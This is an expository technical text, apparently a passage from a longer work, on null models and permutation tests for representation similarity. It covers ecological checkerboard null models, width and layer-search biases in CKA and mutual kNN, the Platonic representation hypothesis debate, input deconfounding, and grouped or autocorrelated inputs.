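In 1975 Jared Diamond described which bird species live on which islands of the Bismarck Archipelago, near New Guinea. Only certain combinations of similar species live together. Some very similar species never share an island, a pattern ecologists call a checkerboard. Diamond attributed these patterns partly to competition. Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff replied in 1979 that a null model without competition produced almost the same patterns. Their null model rearranged the species but kept the number of species on each island and the number of islands each species lived on.

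It was reasonable to ask what chance would produce, because two rare species that each live on 3 of 20 islands and settle independently have no island in common about 60% of the time. Collins and colleagues (2011), who reanalysed the Bismarck birds with newly available data, note that some of these "checkerboard" patterns should occur even if species colonise islands independently. They add that two species may also live on different islands because they need different habitats, or because they only recently split from a common ancestor in different places.

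Diamond's side objected that the constraints had brought competition into the null. To see how this can happen, suppose an archipelago has ten islands of equal size, and two species each live on five of them but never share one. If the species settled independently, perfect separation would have a probability of 1 in 252, or about 0.004. A null that also keeps the number of species on each island allows only arrangements with one species per island. All 252 of these show perfect separation, so p = 1. This null therefore cannot detect competition here, even though the pattern is about as clear as competition could make it.

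Dropping the constraint can lead to unjustified conclusions in other cases. In another invented archipelago, five large islands have both species and five tiny ones have neither. Without the constraint, complete overlap again has a probability of 1 in 252, so the researcher would conclude that the species attract each other, although both may just need space. Keeping the number of species per island fixed again gives p = 1, which is reasonable this time.

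The number of species on an island is therefore a nuisance factor in one archipelago and a result of competition in the other. With many species, the totals no longer determine the whole pattern, so a test that keeps them fixed retains some power, but it can still hide some of the effect of competition. Colwell and Winkler named this problem the Narcissus effect in 1984. They described a null that draws its species from a pool already shaped by competition, so the data are compared with a null that already includes some of competition's effects.

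The Narcissus effect remains a concern in ecology. *The tangled link between β- and γ-diversity* (2016) discusses whether species vary more from site to site in some parts of the world than in others. Regions with more species can be expected to have more varied sites for that reason alone, so the size of the regional species pool looks like a nuisance factor that the null model should keep. However, the article argues that a Narcissus effect weakens conclusions from null models in this field.

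A researcher can avoid this problem by measuring N with something that R could not have influenced. In the two archipelagos, the null could depend on each island's area instead of its number of species. The checkerboard would then remain surprising if the areas were equal, but unequal areas could explain the overlap. Gotelli and Ulrich (2012) similarly recommend including site traits, such as habitat suitability. They also recommend testing null models on artificial data with known amounts of pattern and randomness, which would reveal whether a null keeps the effect it should remove.

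The researcher with the two directions faces the same risk if she estimates the covariance from directions that all contain the link she is looking for. She would do better to use directions for concepts with no plausible connection to truth or politeness.

### When the nuisance factor is the mechanism

One objection is that N is sometimes what we want to know about, so calling it a nuisance assumes the answer. In the earlier example of a layer where one dimension carries 30% of the variance, the truth and politeness directions might each have 30% of their squared length along that dimension, with the same sign, and be otherwise perpendicular. Their cosine would then be √0.30 × √0.30 = 0.30, all of it due to the shared dimension.

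If the dimension comes from a single unit that has enormous activations for every kind of text, the researcher learns nothing from it about truth and politeness in particular. But it might represent approval, since people approve of both, which would be exactly the link the researcher suspected. A null with the full covariance keeps the dimension in either case and gives the same p-value. No calculation on these two vectors can determine which interpretation is right.

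The objection is correct, and the researcher can answer it by making her claim more specific. Rejecting an isotropic null can support the claim that the two directions overlap more than arbitrary directions in a 4,096-dimensional space. The null with the full covariance tests whether they overlap more than unrelated directions in this layer usually do. If she rejects the first null but not the second, she can report both results without contradiction, because the overlap exists and the layer's unequal variance is enough to account for it. She then needs separate evidence about what the dominant dimension represents.

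The same choice arises when R has its effect through N. If training concentrates the variance in fewer dimensions and this makes directions more alike, a null that keeps the trained network's participation ratio will hide the effect. That null can test whether training aligns directions in some further way, but not whether training aligns them at all.

Rejecting a null model does not identify the mechanism either. Ulrich and colleagues (2017) found that competition alone, without any differences between environments, can produce patterns that differ significantly from what common null models predict. Competition sometimes makes species occur together and sometimes keeps them apart, depending on how they interact and how easily they spread. Ulrich and colleagues conclude that such patterns may not be enough to determine which process produced them.

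### Failing to beat the null

When a test against a matched null gives a large p-value, the data are consistent with R being absent, but R may still be present. This is relevant to another objection, that such tests may reject so rarely that researchers will dismiss real relationships.

Researchers often mistake a non-significant difference for evidence that two groups match. *A common misapplication of statistical inference* (Sassenhagen and Alday, 2016) surveyed articles published from 2011 to 2013 in the neurolinguistics journal *Brain & Language*. Researchers in this field often compare two lists of words and want the lists to match in length or frequency. In 58 of the 86 relevant articles, researchers ran significance tests on such known properties of their words or participants, and in 47 of those 58 they made this mistake. With 20 words per list, such a test will often miss even a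 moderate difference.

A non-significant result for the two directions proves little. A cosine is like a correlation over the entries of two vectors, and if ten dimensions carry equal variance, it has about the same precision as a correlation from ten data points. The usual 95% confidence interval around 0.30 then runs from about −0.37 to 0.76. The data are compatible with no relationship, a strong positive one or a moderate negative one, so reporting this interval is more honest than reporting that the directions are unrelated.

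An easier null would make the result significant without strengthening the evidence, which requires more measurements. Suppose the researcher repeats her measurement in 50 independently trained networks, each with a participation ratio of 10, and the average cosine is again 0.30. The standard error of the average is 0.32/√50, or about 0.045, so the result is almost seven standard errors from zero. With this many networks, the matched null has enough power, provided the 50 cosines are independent.

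### Testing the nuisance factor itself

To find how much of the score N explains, a researcher can also compare it with two nulls, one that contains N and one that removes it. Cosines can be positive or negative, so she squares them. The squared cosine of unrelated directions averages 1/PR, where PR is the participation ratio. This average is about 0.0002 for the isotropic null and 0.10 for a null with a participation ratio of 10. The observed squared cosine is 0.30² = 0.09. A null that contains only unequal variance therefore reproduces the score, so N is enough to explain it.

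Testing whether N differs between the data and the null is no substitute for keeping N in the null. Sassenhagen and Alday point out that this kind of test addresses the wrong question, because a difference in N need not influence the result. In one of their simulations, the two lists had 20 words each, and the effect under study was two standard deviations. The lists also differed by one standard deviation in a nuisance factor that had a correlation of 0.75 with the outcome. Discarding every study with a significant difference in the nuisance factor would have removed more than 60% of the studies, despite the large effect.

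The shortcut can also miss a difference that matters. With few vectors, participation ratios of 10 and 20 might not differ significantly, yet a null with a ratio of 20 would give a false alarm rate of about 17% for data with a ratio of 10. Sassenhagen and Alday recommend describing such differences without a significance test and including the nuisance factors in the statistical model of the outcome. Including these factors is another way to condition on N. The model's estimates become imprecise when N and R nearly always occur together, and if they always do, no null model can separate them.

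Even if N alone could produce the score, it may not have been responsible, since R may also be present. To find out, the researcher can test a case where N is weak. In the example with the dominant dimension, she could remove that dimension from both vectors and recompute the cosine. The other 4,095 dimensions have equal variance, so the standard deviation under the null falls to 0.016, and a cosine of 0.05 would be about three standard deviations from chance. If the cosine drops from 0.30 to about zero, the dominant dimension was responsible for the whole score. If it only drops to 0.25, the two directions have something else in common.

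## Permuting inputs to correct for width and layer search

Larger networks usually have wider layers, so width is a nuisance factor in any study of how similarity changes with size. Huh and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known study of this kind. They gave vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. More capable language models had higher similarity scores with the vision models. They concluded that as networks grow, even those trained on different kinds of data converge toward a common representation of reality.

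For each pair of models, Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. A larger language model therefore had two advantages unrelated to convergence: wider layers and more of them to search. Gröger and colleagues measured how much of the trend these advantages could explain and found that this depended on the score. Huh and colleagues relied mainly on mutual kNN, and *Back into Plato's Cave* notes that they saw only a weak trend with CKA, but later studies reported convergence with CKA and similar scores.

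### How width raises CKA

Suppose X and Y each have n rows and d columns, filled with independent random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1. The two matrices have no relationship, and their CKA follows from counting entries. (Subtracting the column means changes n to n − 1, which we can ignore here.)

1. Each entry of XᵀY is a sum of n products with mean 0 and variance 1, so its square averages n. There are d² entries, so ‖XᵀY‖² is about nd².
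2. Each of the d diagonal entries of XᵀX is a sum of n squares, or about n, and together their squares add up to about dn². The other entries behave like those of XᵀY and add about nd². So ‖XᵀX‖² is about nd(n + d), and the same holds for Y.
3. CKA divides the first quantity by ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖, which gives

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd(n + d)) = d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, the chance-level baseline is 0.43 for layers of 768 units and 0.80 for layers of 4,096 units. For 200 inputs and 8,192 units, the formula gives 0.976, which matches the value Tang and colleagues measured. Adding inputs lowers the baseline slowly, and reaching 0.05 at 4,096 units would take about 78,000 inputs.

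If the two layers have different widths, the baseline is the geometric mean of their separate values. The table gives this baseline for a vision model with 768 units and language models of increasing width, again with 1,024 inputs and no relationship between the models.

| Units in the language model's layer | CKA with an equally wide layer | CKA with a 768-unit layer | Mutual kNN, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
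| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.0098 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.0098 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.0098 |

Anyone who plotted the third column against model size would see convergence.

Mutual kNN avoids this problem because its chance level does not depend on layer width. Each input has n − 1 possible neighbours, and k of them are its neighbours in X. If Y is unrelated to X, each neighbour in Y has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being a neighbour in X, so the average share of common neighbours is 10/1,023 when k = 10 and n = 1,024. The researcher can keep k the same for every model.

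Width also inflates CKA between related representations. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two Gaussian representations share a signal and the number of inputs stays fixed, CKA approaches 1 as width grows, however weak the signal. In the approximation above, if CKA would be c with unlimited inputs, it is measured as (nc + d)/(n + d). A true value of 0.25 becomes 0.57 at 768 units and 0.85 at 4,096. Subtracting the baseline and dividing by 1 minus the baseline recovers the true value in both cases, since (0.57 − 0.43)/(1 − 0.43) and (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) are both 0.25.

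### Effective dimension instead of width

Real activations do not vary equally in every direction. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA over all row permutations for any two representations:

baseline = √(PR(X) · PR(Y)) / (n − 1)

where PR is the participation ratio of the n centred rows. The reason is that averaging YYᵀ over every shuffle makes all its diagonal entries equal and all its off-diagonal entries equal. Because the rows of a centred matrix of inner products add up to zero, the numerator of CKA then depends only on the two diagonal sums and equals their product divided by n − 1. Dividing by ‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖ gives the formula. In the example with five inputs and a single unit per network, both participation ratios are 1, so the baseline is 1/4, which matches the average over all 120 orders.

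For normally distributed data with a true participation ratio P on both sides, the baseline is about P/(n + P), which is the earlier formula with P in place of d. A layer of 4,096 units with a participation ratio of 100 has a baseline of 0.09 instead of 0.80, and extra units raise the baseline only if they spread the variance over more dimensions. The exact formula uses the participation ratio of the sample, because the shuffled copies reuse the same rows.

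Row permutation accounts for all this without a formula, which helps when a score's baseline changes in unexpected ways. The average canonical correlation is one such score. It measures how well linear combinations of units in one layer match those in the other, and its baseline peaks when the width is close to the number of inputs, then falls. Gröger and colleagues also checked the correction on vision models that differ within each family only in width. Using the same 1,024 images throughout, they found that the amount the permutation test subtracted from CKA grew with the combined width of the two layers (correlation 0.88).

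### Searching through layers

A 12-layer vision model and a 32-layer language model have 384 layer pairs, and the highest of 384 scores will exceed the average score even if none of the layers are related. For independent, normally distributed scores, the highest of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 10,000 is 3.9 above it. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected maximum over M pairs rises no faster than √(log M), whether or not the pairs are independent. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so searching the layer pairs of real networks inflates the maximum less than searching the same number of independent scores would.

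With 1,024 inputs, luck adds little to the score in absolute terms. If the inputs contributed independently to mutual kNN, its standard deviation under the null would be about 0.001, and searching through 10,000 pairs would add only about 0.004.

CKA's second problem is that its baseline differs from layer to layer. Suppose a vision layer has a participation ratio of 100, and two layers of a language model have ratios of 25 and 400. With 1,024 inputs, the formula gives baselines of 0.05 and 0.20. If neither layer is related to the vision layer, the search will almost always pick the layer with the higher baseline. A deeper network is more likely to contain a layer with an unusually high baseline, and if it is also wider, the two nuisance factors reinforce each other.

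### The calibration step by step

The null model has to include the search. Gröger and colleagues proceed as follows for models A and B:

1. Compute the score for every layer pair and take the highest, T.
2. Draw one random order of the inputs and apply it to the rows of every layer of B.
3. Recompute the score for every layer pair and take the highest again. This gives one null score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K null scores.
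5. Put T and the null scores in ascending order. The critical value τ is the one in position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, where α is the permitted rate of false alarms. With 200 null scores and α = 0.05, it is number 191 of 201.
6. Rescale the observed score:

calibrated score = (T − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if T is below τ

The permutation p-value uses the same null scores. If T exceeds τ in this example, at most ten of the 201 values are as high as T, so p is at most 10/201, just under 0.05. The rescaling keeps a perfect score at 1 and sets scores that chance could easily produce to 0. It resembles the correction that recovered 0.25 above, but subtracts the critical value instead of the average null score, so it is slightly stricter.

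Taking the maximum in step 3 is essential. If a researcher calibrated each of the 384 pairs separately and then picked the best, about 19 unrelated pairs would exceed their own 5% thresholds. Gröger and colleagues demonstrated this with pairs of artificial models made of random numbers, with 2 to 128 layers each. The highest CKA rose with the number of layers, even when they calibrated each layer pair separately. It stayed level only when they calibrated the maximum.

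Using one order for all layers in each round preserves the resemblance between layers of the same network. Suppose all of B's layers were copies of one another. Searching them would not raise the best score, because they would all score the same. The shuffled copies would also score the same if they shared an order. If each layer were shuffled separately, the null maximum would be taken over many different draws and be too high, which would reduce the power of the test.

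The procedure takes little compute for scores based on comparisons between inputs, because shuffling the rows of Y only reorders the rows and columns of its matrix of inner products, so that matrix has to be computed just once. Gröger and colleagues report that 200 shuffles on an older graphics card take 20 milliseconds per layer pair for CKA and 52 for mutual kNN. However, shuffling also breaks up any groups among the inputs, so the procedure corrects for width and layer search but not for shared group structure.

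### What happened to the trend

Gröger and colleagues applied the calibration to all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models, using the same 1,024 images and captions as Huh and colleagues. Every pair was significant under both CKA and mutual kNN, so vision and language models do have something in common. Most pairs had a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles.

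Convergence is a different claim because it requires similarity to increase with capability. The next table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity score before and after calibration.

| Score | Before | After | Model pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 | 204 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 | 204 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 | 48 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 204 |
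| Mutual kNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 204 |

The Procrustes score measures how closely one representation fits the other after the best rotation or reflection. It takes longer to compute, so Gröger and colleagues tested it only on the four vision models in the DINOv2 family. On those 48 pairs, the correlation for linear CKA itself fell from 0.92 to 0.31, so Procrustes behaved much like CKA.

Mutual kNN changed little because every model pair has nearly the same baseline, and subtracting the same amount from every score does not affect a correlation. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours as they become more capable. They found the same pattern with video models.

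They also describe the CKA trend as having disappeared, but the correlation is still 0.45. The 204 pairs involve only 12 language models, and the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.45 across 12 independent points runs from about −0.17 to 0.81. The results remove most of the evidence for convergence in CKA, but they are compatible with a fairly strong trend as well as with none.

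### Comparison with debiased CKA

Debiased CKA, the corrected formula that leaves out the diagonal, averages zero under row permutation at every width. Shi and colleagues give its standard deviation as √(2/(n(n − 3))), which is 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, where the two matrices always had the same width, calibrated CKA came very close to debiased CKA. The agreement should be worse when the widths differ.

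To see why, extend the earlier approximation to widths p and q:

CKA ≈ (nc + √(pq)) / √((n + p)(n + q))

Suppose a vision layer has 768 units and its true CKA with a language model's layer is 0.20. If the language model's layer grows from 1,024 to 8,192 units, the raw score rises from 0.57 to 0.67. The baseline rises from 0.46 to 0.62, and the calibrated score falls from 0.20 to 0.13. A reader would infer convergence from the raw scores and divergence from the calibrated ones, although the true CKA is constant. Debiased CKA would be about 0.20 in both cases because it corrects the denominator too. With real activations, participation ratios replace the widths, so the error may be smaller, but debiased CKA is still safer for comparing the strength of similarity across sizes. Permutation still provides the p-value, and it works for scores that have no debiased version.

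The drop in the table from 0.65 to −0.01, which Gröger and colleagues report for debiased CKA after calibration, is hard to explain. The baseline of debiased CKA is already zero, so calibration should subtract only a small, nearly constant amount. That would hardly affect a correlation unless the scores were tiny. Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the trends of debiased CKA by 0.06 or less in four families of language models. They measured trends differently, by averaging rank correlations with model size within each family, but this doesn't obviously account for the discrepancy. Until someone resolves it, the −0.01 is weak evidence against convergence.

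### Calibrating a maximum can reverse a trend

Shi and colleagues argue that the CKA trend may have weakened because Gröger and colleagues calibrated a maximum over layers. In an invented example, a small language model has a highest CKA of 0.70 and a critical value of 0.60, so its calibrated score is (0.70 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.25. A larger model has a highest CKA of 0.74 and a critical value of 0.68, so its calibrated score is (0.74 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. The larger model has the higher raw score but the lower calibrated score, because its raw score is 0.04 higher while its critical value is 0.08 higher.

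The layers with the highest observed score may not be the ones with the highest null scores. If the best match is between middle layers with low baselines, and some other layer has a very high baseline, the calibration compares the match to a threshold set by that other layer. The p-value remains valid because the search could have picked either, but the calibrated score no longer measures how far the best pair's similarity exceeds its own baseline.

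Shi and colleagues found that the critical value closely follows the largest baseline among the layer pairs. In three of the four families, they predicted it from the features of individual models before computing any score that involved the new models. The effect on the CKA trend varied widely:

| Language models | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
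| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In Pythia, the raw score rose by 0.024 with each doubling of model size and the critical value by only 0.0063, so the trend remained after calibration. In the other families, the largest baseline grew at least as fast as the score. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, the calibrated CKA trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence (in the overall arrangement of the inputs) remains an open question.

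Some of their other results make a simple conclusion difficult. Calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, to −0.88, although they had predicted that it would not. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA comparisons include only three models each. Three sizes have six possible orders, so no p-value for these trends can be below 1/6. Data preparation also matters. Huh and colleagues had limited extreme activations before scaling each vector to length 1. With scaling alone, the trends for BLOOMZ at middle depth changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mutual kNN. Mutual kNN is therefore robust to width and layer search but not to every analysis choice.

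### What happens with more inputs

*Back into Plato's Cave* challenges the evidence from mutual kNN. Among 1,024 inputs, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% and may not be very close. Two models might both match a car to another car only because the set contains few cars. The study kept the same 1,024 images and captions as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. For a DINOv2 vision model and an OpenLLaMA language model, mutual kNN at k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 inputs to 0.008 with 15 million. At k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

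As the collection grew from 1,024 to one million inputs, the overlap at k = 1 between two vision models or two language models fell by at most half, while the overlap between vision and language models fell by a factor of 50. Models can therefore still agree in the larger collection. The same-kind pairs serve as a ceiling, and the vision-language pairs fall far below it when only close neighbours count. If k grows with the collection, so that the neighbours are always the closest 1%, the overlap between vision and language models stays about the same. *Back into Plato's Cave* concludes that the models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

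Calibration against chance cannot answer this objection. With 15 million inputs and k = 10, chance overlap is 10 divided by 15 million, or 0.00000067, so subtracting it leaves 0.008 essentially unchanged. *Back into Plato's Cave* puts the observed overlap at about 800 times chance for 15 million inputs and says that this enrichment is not the quantity at issue. The figure of 800 appears to be wrong, since 0.008 is about 12,000 times 0.00000067. The enrichment would be about 15,000 at k = 1 and could not exceed 100 at k = n/100. An overlap of 0.008 at k = 10 would be 800 times chance with one million inputs, so the figure may belong to the smaller collection.

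The correction strengthens the evidence that vision and language models share something, but it does not weaken the objection. With 1,024 inputs, the overlap is 0.135, an enrichment of 14 times over chance. As the collection grows, enrichment rises to 12,000 while the overlap falls by 94%. Two identical representations would have an overlap of 1 at every size, so enrichment is a poor measure of how close two models are to being identical. Some of the remaining overlap may not reflect shared meaning. Most of the matches inspected in the study's larger collections were near-duplicates, such as slightly different crops of the same picture.

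Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the decline to a change of scale. With k fixed, the nearest neighbors in a larger collection are closer together, so the results for 1,024 and 15 million inputs measure agreement over different distances. In their own experiment with photographs, the median overlap between vision and language models at k = 10 fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384, a slope of −0.57 on logarithmic axes. Unrelated models would have a slope of −1, because chance overlap, k/(n − 1), is almost inversely proportional to n. Pairs of vision models had a slope of −0.21, and pairs of language models that differed only in their random seeds had a slope of −0.01. Agreement between vision and language models therefore falls faster than agreement within one kind of model, but more slowly than chance overlap. This result fits the account in *Back into Plato's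 Cave*, in which the structure that models share is mostly coarse.

The trend with capability also depends on scale. With one million inputs, *Back into Plato's Cave* found that stronger language models no longer had a higher overlap with DINOv2 at k = 10, but the trend returned at k = n/100. In a separate test of 55 language models with the original 1,024 inputs, recent models' similarity to DINOv2 levelled off when capability was measured with benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. The trend partly continued with the older benchmarks of everyday language prediction.

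### Neighbours, trees and distances

Gröger and colleagues contrast local agreement with global disagreement, but mutual kNN and CKA also differ in another way. Mutual kNN uses only which inputs are neighbours, while CKA depends on numerical similarities. You, Jang and colleagues tried to separate these two differences in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026). They needed a score that covers the whole set of inputs yet ignores exact distances, and chose the overlap of minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree links all n inputs with n − 1 connections of the smallest possible total length. The score is the share of connections that two models' trees have in common.

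You and colleagues used the same 204 model pairs and the same calibration, including the maximum over layers, to compare the models' minimum spanning trees. The trees overlapped significantly for every pair, and the overlap generally rose with model size. They conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. But Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the connection between each input and its nearest neighbour. These connections made up about 88% of those the trees shared, so the tree score mostly repeats mutual kNN at k = 1. The remaining connections, which join separate clusters, also overlapped more than expected by chance in at least 93% of pairs. However, Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grows with model size, which global convergence would require.

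There is more agreement about distances, although one of the tests is weak. Gröger and colleagues computed CKA from a kernel, a function that turns the distance between two inputs into a similarity, and made it so narrow that only very close inputs counted. The raw scores were near 1 and the calibrated scores near 0. They infer that models agree on which inputs are close but not on how close they are. But if the vectors have length 1, as in the procedure of Huh and colleagues, this test could hardly have detected agreement on distances. The average image in the set has a cosine of 0.80 with its nearest neighbour in DINOv2, and the kernel turns this into a similarity of about 0.000000002, which leaves almost nothing except the similarity of each input to itself.

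You and colleagues designed a better test. They kept the neighbours that two models share but gave each one less weight if the models placed it at different relative distances. At a moderate tolerance, which reduces the weight to 0.37 for a distance mismatch of about 10%, the calibrated score kept 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. At a tolerance ten times stricter, it kept only about 6% in both cases. Some drop is inevitable because the weights can only lower the score. The score also rose less steeply with model size as the tolerance became stricter, for both neighbours and trees, which is more informative than the drop itself.

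### Where the dispute stands

As of October 2026, the better-supported form of convergence is limited to coarse neighbourhoods. More capable language models agree more with vision models about which inputs are among the closest 1%, and this trend survives correction for width and layer search, though it may have levelled off in recent models. None of these studies supports the stronger idea that vision and language models are converging on the same representation, which would also require agreement on fine distinctions. With detailed 500-word captions, *Back into Plato's Cave* found that the similarity between vision and language models was 83–92% of the similarity between vision models in CKA, but only 51–58% in RSA, which accounts for the order of all the distances.

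Whether global similarity grows with size remains unsettled. A convincing test would need more than three sizes per family and should, where possible, vary width separately from depth and capability. Researchers could choose the layers on one set of inputs and measure similarity on another. Using debiased CKA for the first step would avoid favouring layers with high baselines. The similarity measured on the second set would need no correction for the search, because those inputs were not used to choose the layers.

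## Keeping shared inputs and sample order in the null

Permuting the rows of one matrix keeps the width of every layer, but it removes more than the relationship under test. It also pairs rows from different inputs and scrambles any sample order in that matrix, such as the order of video frames. Shared inputs and sample order can each produce a high score between networks that have learned nothing in common.

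### Random networks with the same images

Suppose a researcher passes 1,000 images through two untrained linear layers, each with d = 512 units and its own random weights. Let Z be the centred matrix of images, with one row per image and one column per pixel, and let each layer's weights W be independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The layer's activations are ZW, and their inner products form the matrix ZWWᵀZᵀ. The average of WWᵀ is the identity matrix, so the average of ZWWᵀZᵀ is ZZᵀ, the matrix of inner products of the images. Images with similar pixels therefore tend to have similar activations in both layers, even though the layers have different weights.

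Averaging the numerator and denominator of CKA over the random weights gives

CKA ≈ d / (d + 1 + PR)

where PR is the participation ratio of the images. If PR is 20, the two layers have a CKA of about 0.96. Their baseline under row permutation is about 0.02, so the permutation test gives the lowest possible p-value. The test is correct, because the layers do have the images in common. But neither layer has learned anything, so the score cannot be evidence that they learned the same thing. Nonlinear units distort the inner products, but wide random layers of the same type distort them in nearly the same way.

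### Regressing out the input similarity

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, proposed subtracting the input similarity from each network's matrix before comparing the two. For CKA, the correction has four steps:

1. Compute the matrix of inner products for the raw inputs, K₀, and for the two representations, K₁ and K₂.
2. Find the number α₁ that makes K₁ − α₁K₀ as small as possible in Frobenius norm, and keep this remainder. Do the same for K₂.
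3. Set the negative eigenvalues of each remainder to zero and rescale it, because CKA needs matrices that could be inner products.
4. Compute CKA from the two remainders.

The correction for RSA uses distances instead of inner products and needs no third step.

If all three matrices are centred and we leave out step 3, the result is a partial correlation:

corrected CKA = (c₁₂ − c₁₀c₂₀) / √((1 − c₁₀²)(1 − c₂₀²))

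where c₁₂ is the CKA between the networks, and c₁₀ and c₂₀ are their CKA scores with the inputs. Suppose both networks have a CKA of 0.95 with the inputs. A score of 0.90 between them then becomes −0.03, and a score of 0.95 becomes 0.49. The correction therefore separates scores that were almost equal, but it magnifies measurement noise in the same way.

Cui and colleagues illustrate the problem with 20 small photographs and the first layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier. They made two "random" networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained one. The CKA between these two was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the trained network and a fine-tuned copy. After the correction, the fine-tuned pair scored 0.72 and the random pair 0.43, which is a more plausible order. The random pair's 0.43 may still be little more than chance. With 20 inputs, the baseline of CKA is the participation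 ratio divided by 19, so remainders with a ratio of about 8 would have a baseline close to 0.43.

Cui and colleagues ran a larger test on 50 pairs of random networks and 50 pairs of trained ones. In each trained pair, one network had learned from the ImageNet photo collection and the other from CIFAR-10, a set of smaller photographs. They measured the share of trained pairs that scored above the range of the random pairs. Averaged over the network's eight blocks of layers, the correction raised this share from 24% to 50% for CKA and from 2% to 25% for RSA. In the third and fourth blocks, none of the trained pairs scored above the random range with ordinary CKA, but all of them did with corrected CKA. In the last four blocks, none did with either version.

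The correction changed the sign of one result. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual language model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, then compared each version with the original on sentences in that version's language. Differences between the sets of sentences therefore affected the uncorrected scores. They expected greater similarity for languages closer to English, the language with the most data in the original training. The rank correlation between CKA and closeness to English was −0.23 before the correction and 0.72 after it, though four languages are too few for this to be strong evidence. In another test, which related the similarity of image classifiers to how differently they performed on corrupted photographs, the average correlation rose only from 0.139 to 0.145.

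Regression cannot distinguish input similarity that a network passed on by default from similarity that it learned to keep. Two networks trained to compress images might both learn to preserve the distances between them. Their matrices would be close to multiples of K₀, and the correction would leave mostly noise. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that input similarity can be a feature worth keeping in some neuroscience applications. They also expect the correction to change little when the networks are compared on the same dataset that they were all trained on.

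The regression also assumes that input similarity contributes linearly to a network's similarity matrix, which may be less accurate in deep layers. Cui and colleagues tried subtracting the previous layer's similarity instead of the input's. This helped in deep blocks, but it discards what the earlier layers computed.

Some studies from 2025 and 2026 avoid subtraction by giving the comparison cases the same inputs. Zhu and colleagues shuffle hidden units, which leaves the inputs matched. Tang and colleagues measure how similar unrelated language models are when they read the same text. Other studies run untrained networks on the same inputs. These methods leave the observed score unchanged and require no assumption about how input similarity affects it. But each is useful for a narrower question. For example, a comparison with unrelated trained models helps show whether two models are unusually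 similar, but not how much of their similarity comes from the inputs.

### Grouped inputs

Groups among the inputs cause a related problem. Return to the 200 sentences, ten from each of twenty documents, and take two unrelated networks with one unit each. Suppose that two sentences from the same document have correlated activations, with a correlation of ρ₁ in one network and ρ₂ in the other. With m sentences per document and n in total, the correlation between the two units has a variance of about

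Var(r) ≈ (1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ρ₂) / n

If ρ₁ and ρ₂ are both 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.127. Shuffling individual sentences produces a null distribution with a standard deviation of only 0.071, so a test with a 5% threshold gives a false positive about 28% of the time.

Restricted permutations solve this by allowing only some of the possible orders. Swapping whole documents keeps the resemblance among sentences of the same document in both networks and breaks only the pairing of documents across the networks. This tests whether the networks have anything in common, provided the documents have the same number of sentences. Shuffling sentences within each document also keeps the document pairing, so a small p-value means that the networks share structure finer than which document a sentence came from. If both networks only sort sentences by topic, swapping documents should give a small p-value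 and shuffling within documents should not.

The same idea can keep part of the input similarity without a regression. A researcher could sort images into groups with similar pixels and shuffle only within groups. Smaller groups keep more of the similarity but leave fewer differences for the test to detect.

### Two unrelated series

Measurements taken in sequence usually resemble their neighbours, a property called autocorrelation. Suppose two unrelated series each have 1,000 values and a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.9, so that each value has a correlation of 0.9 with the next. In the simplest model of such a series, the correlation is 0.9² = 0.81 at two steps, 0.9³ at three, and so on. The correlation between the two series then has a variance of about

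Var(r) ≈ (1/n) · Σₖ ρ₁(k)ρ₂(k) = (1/n) · (1 + 0.81) / (1 − 0.81)

where ρ₁(k) and ρ₂(k) are the autocorrelations at k steps, and the sum runs over all positive and negative k. The last fraction is 9.5, so the standard deviation is √(9.5/1000), or about 0.098. For 1,000 independent values it would be 0.032. The series contain about as much information as 105 independent pairs.

By the usual calculation, an observed correlation of 0.12 is 3.8 standard deviations from zero, with a p-value of about 0.00015. With the correct standard deviation, it is only 1.2 standard deviations from zero, and the p-value is 0.22. Row permutation destroys the autocorrelation of the series it shuffles, so its false alarm rate at the 5% threshold is about 53%. This happens only when both series are autocorrelated. If either has independent values, every term of the sum except k = 0 vanishes, and the usual standard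 deviation of 0.032 is correct.

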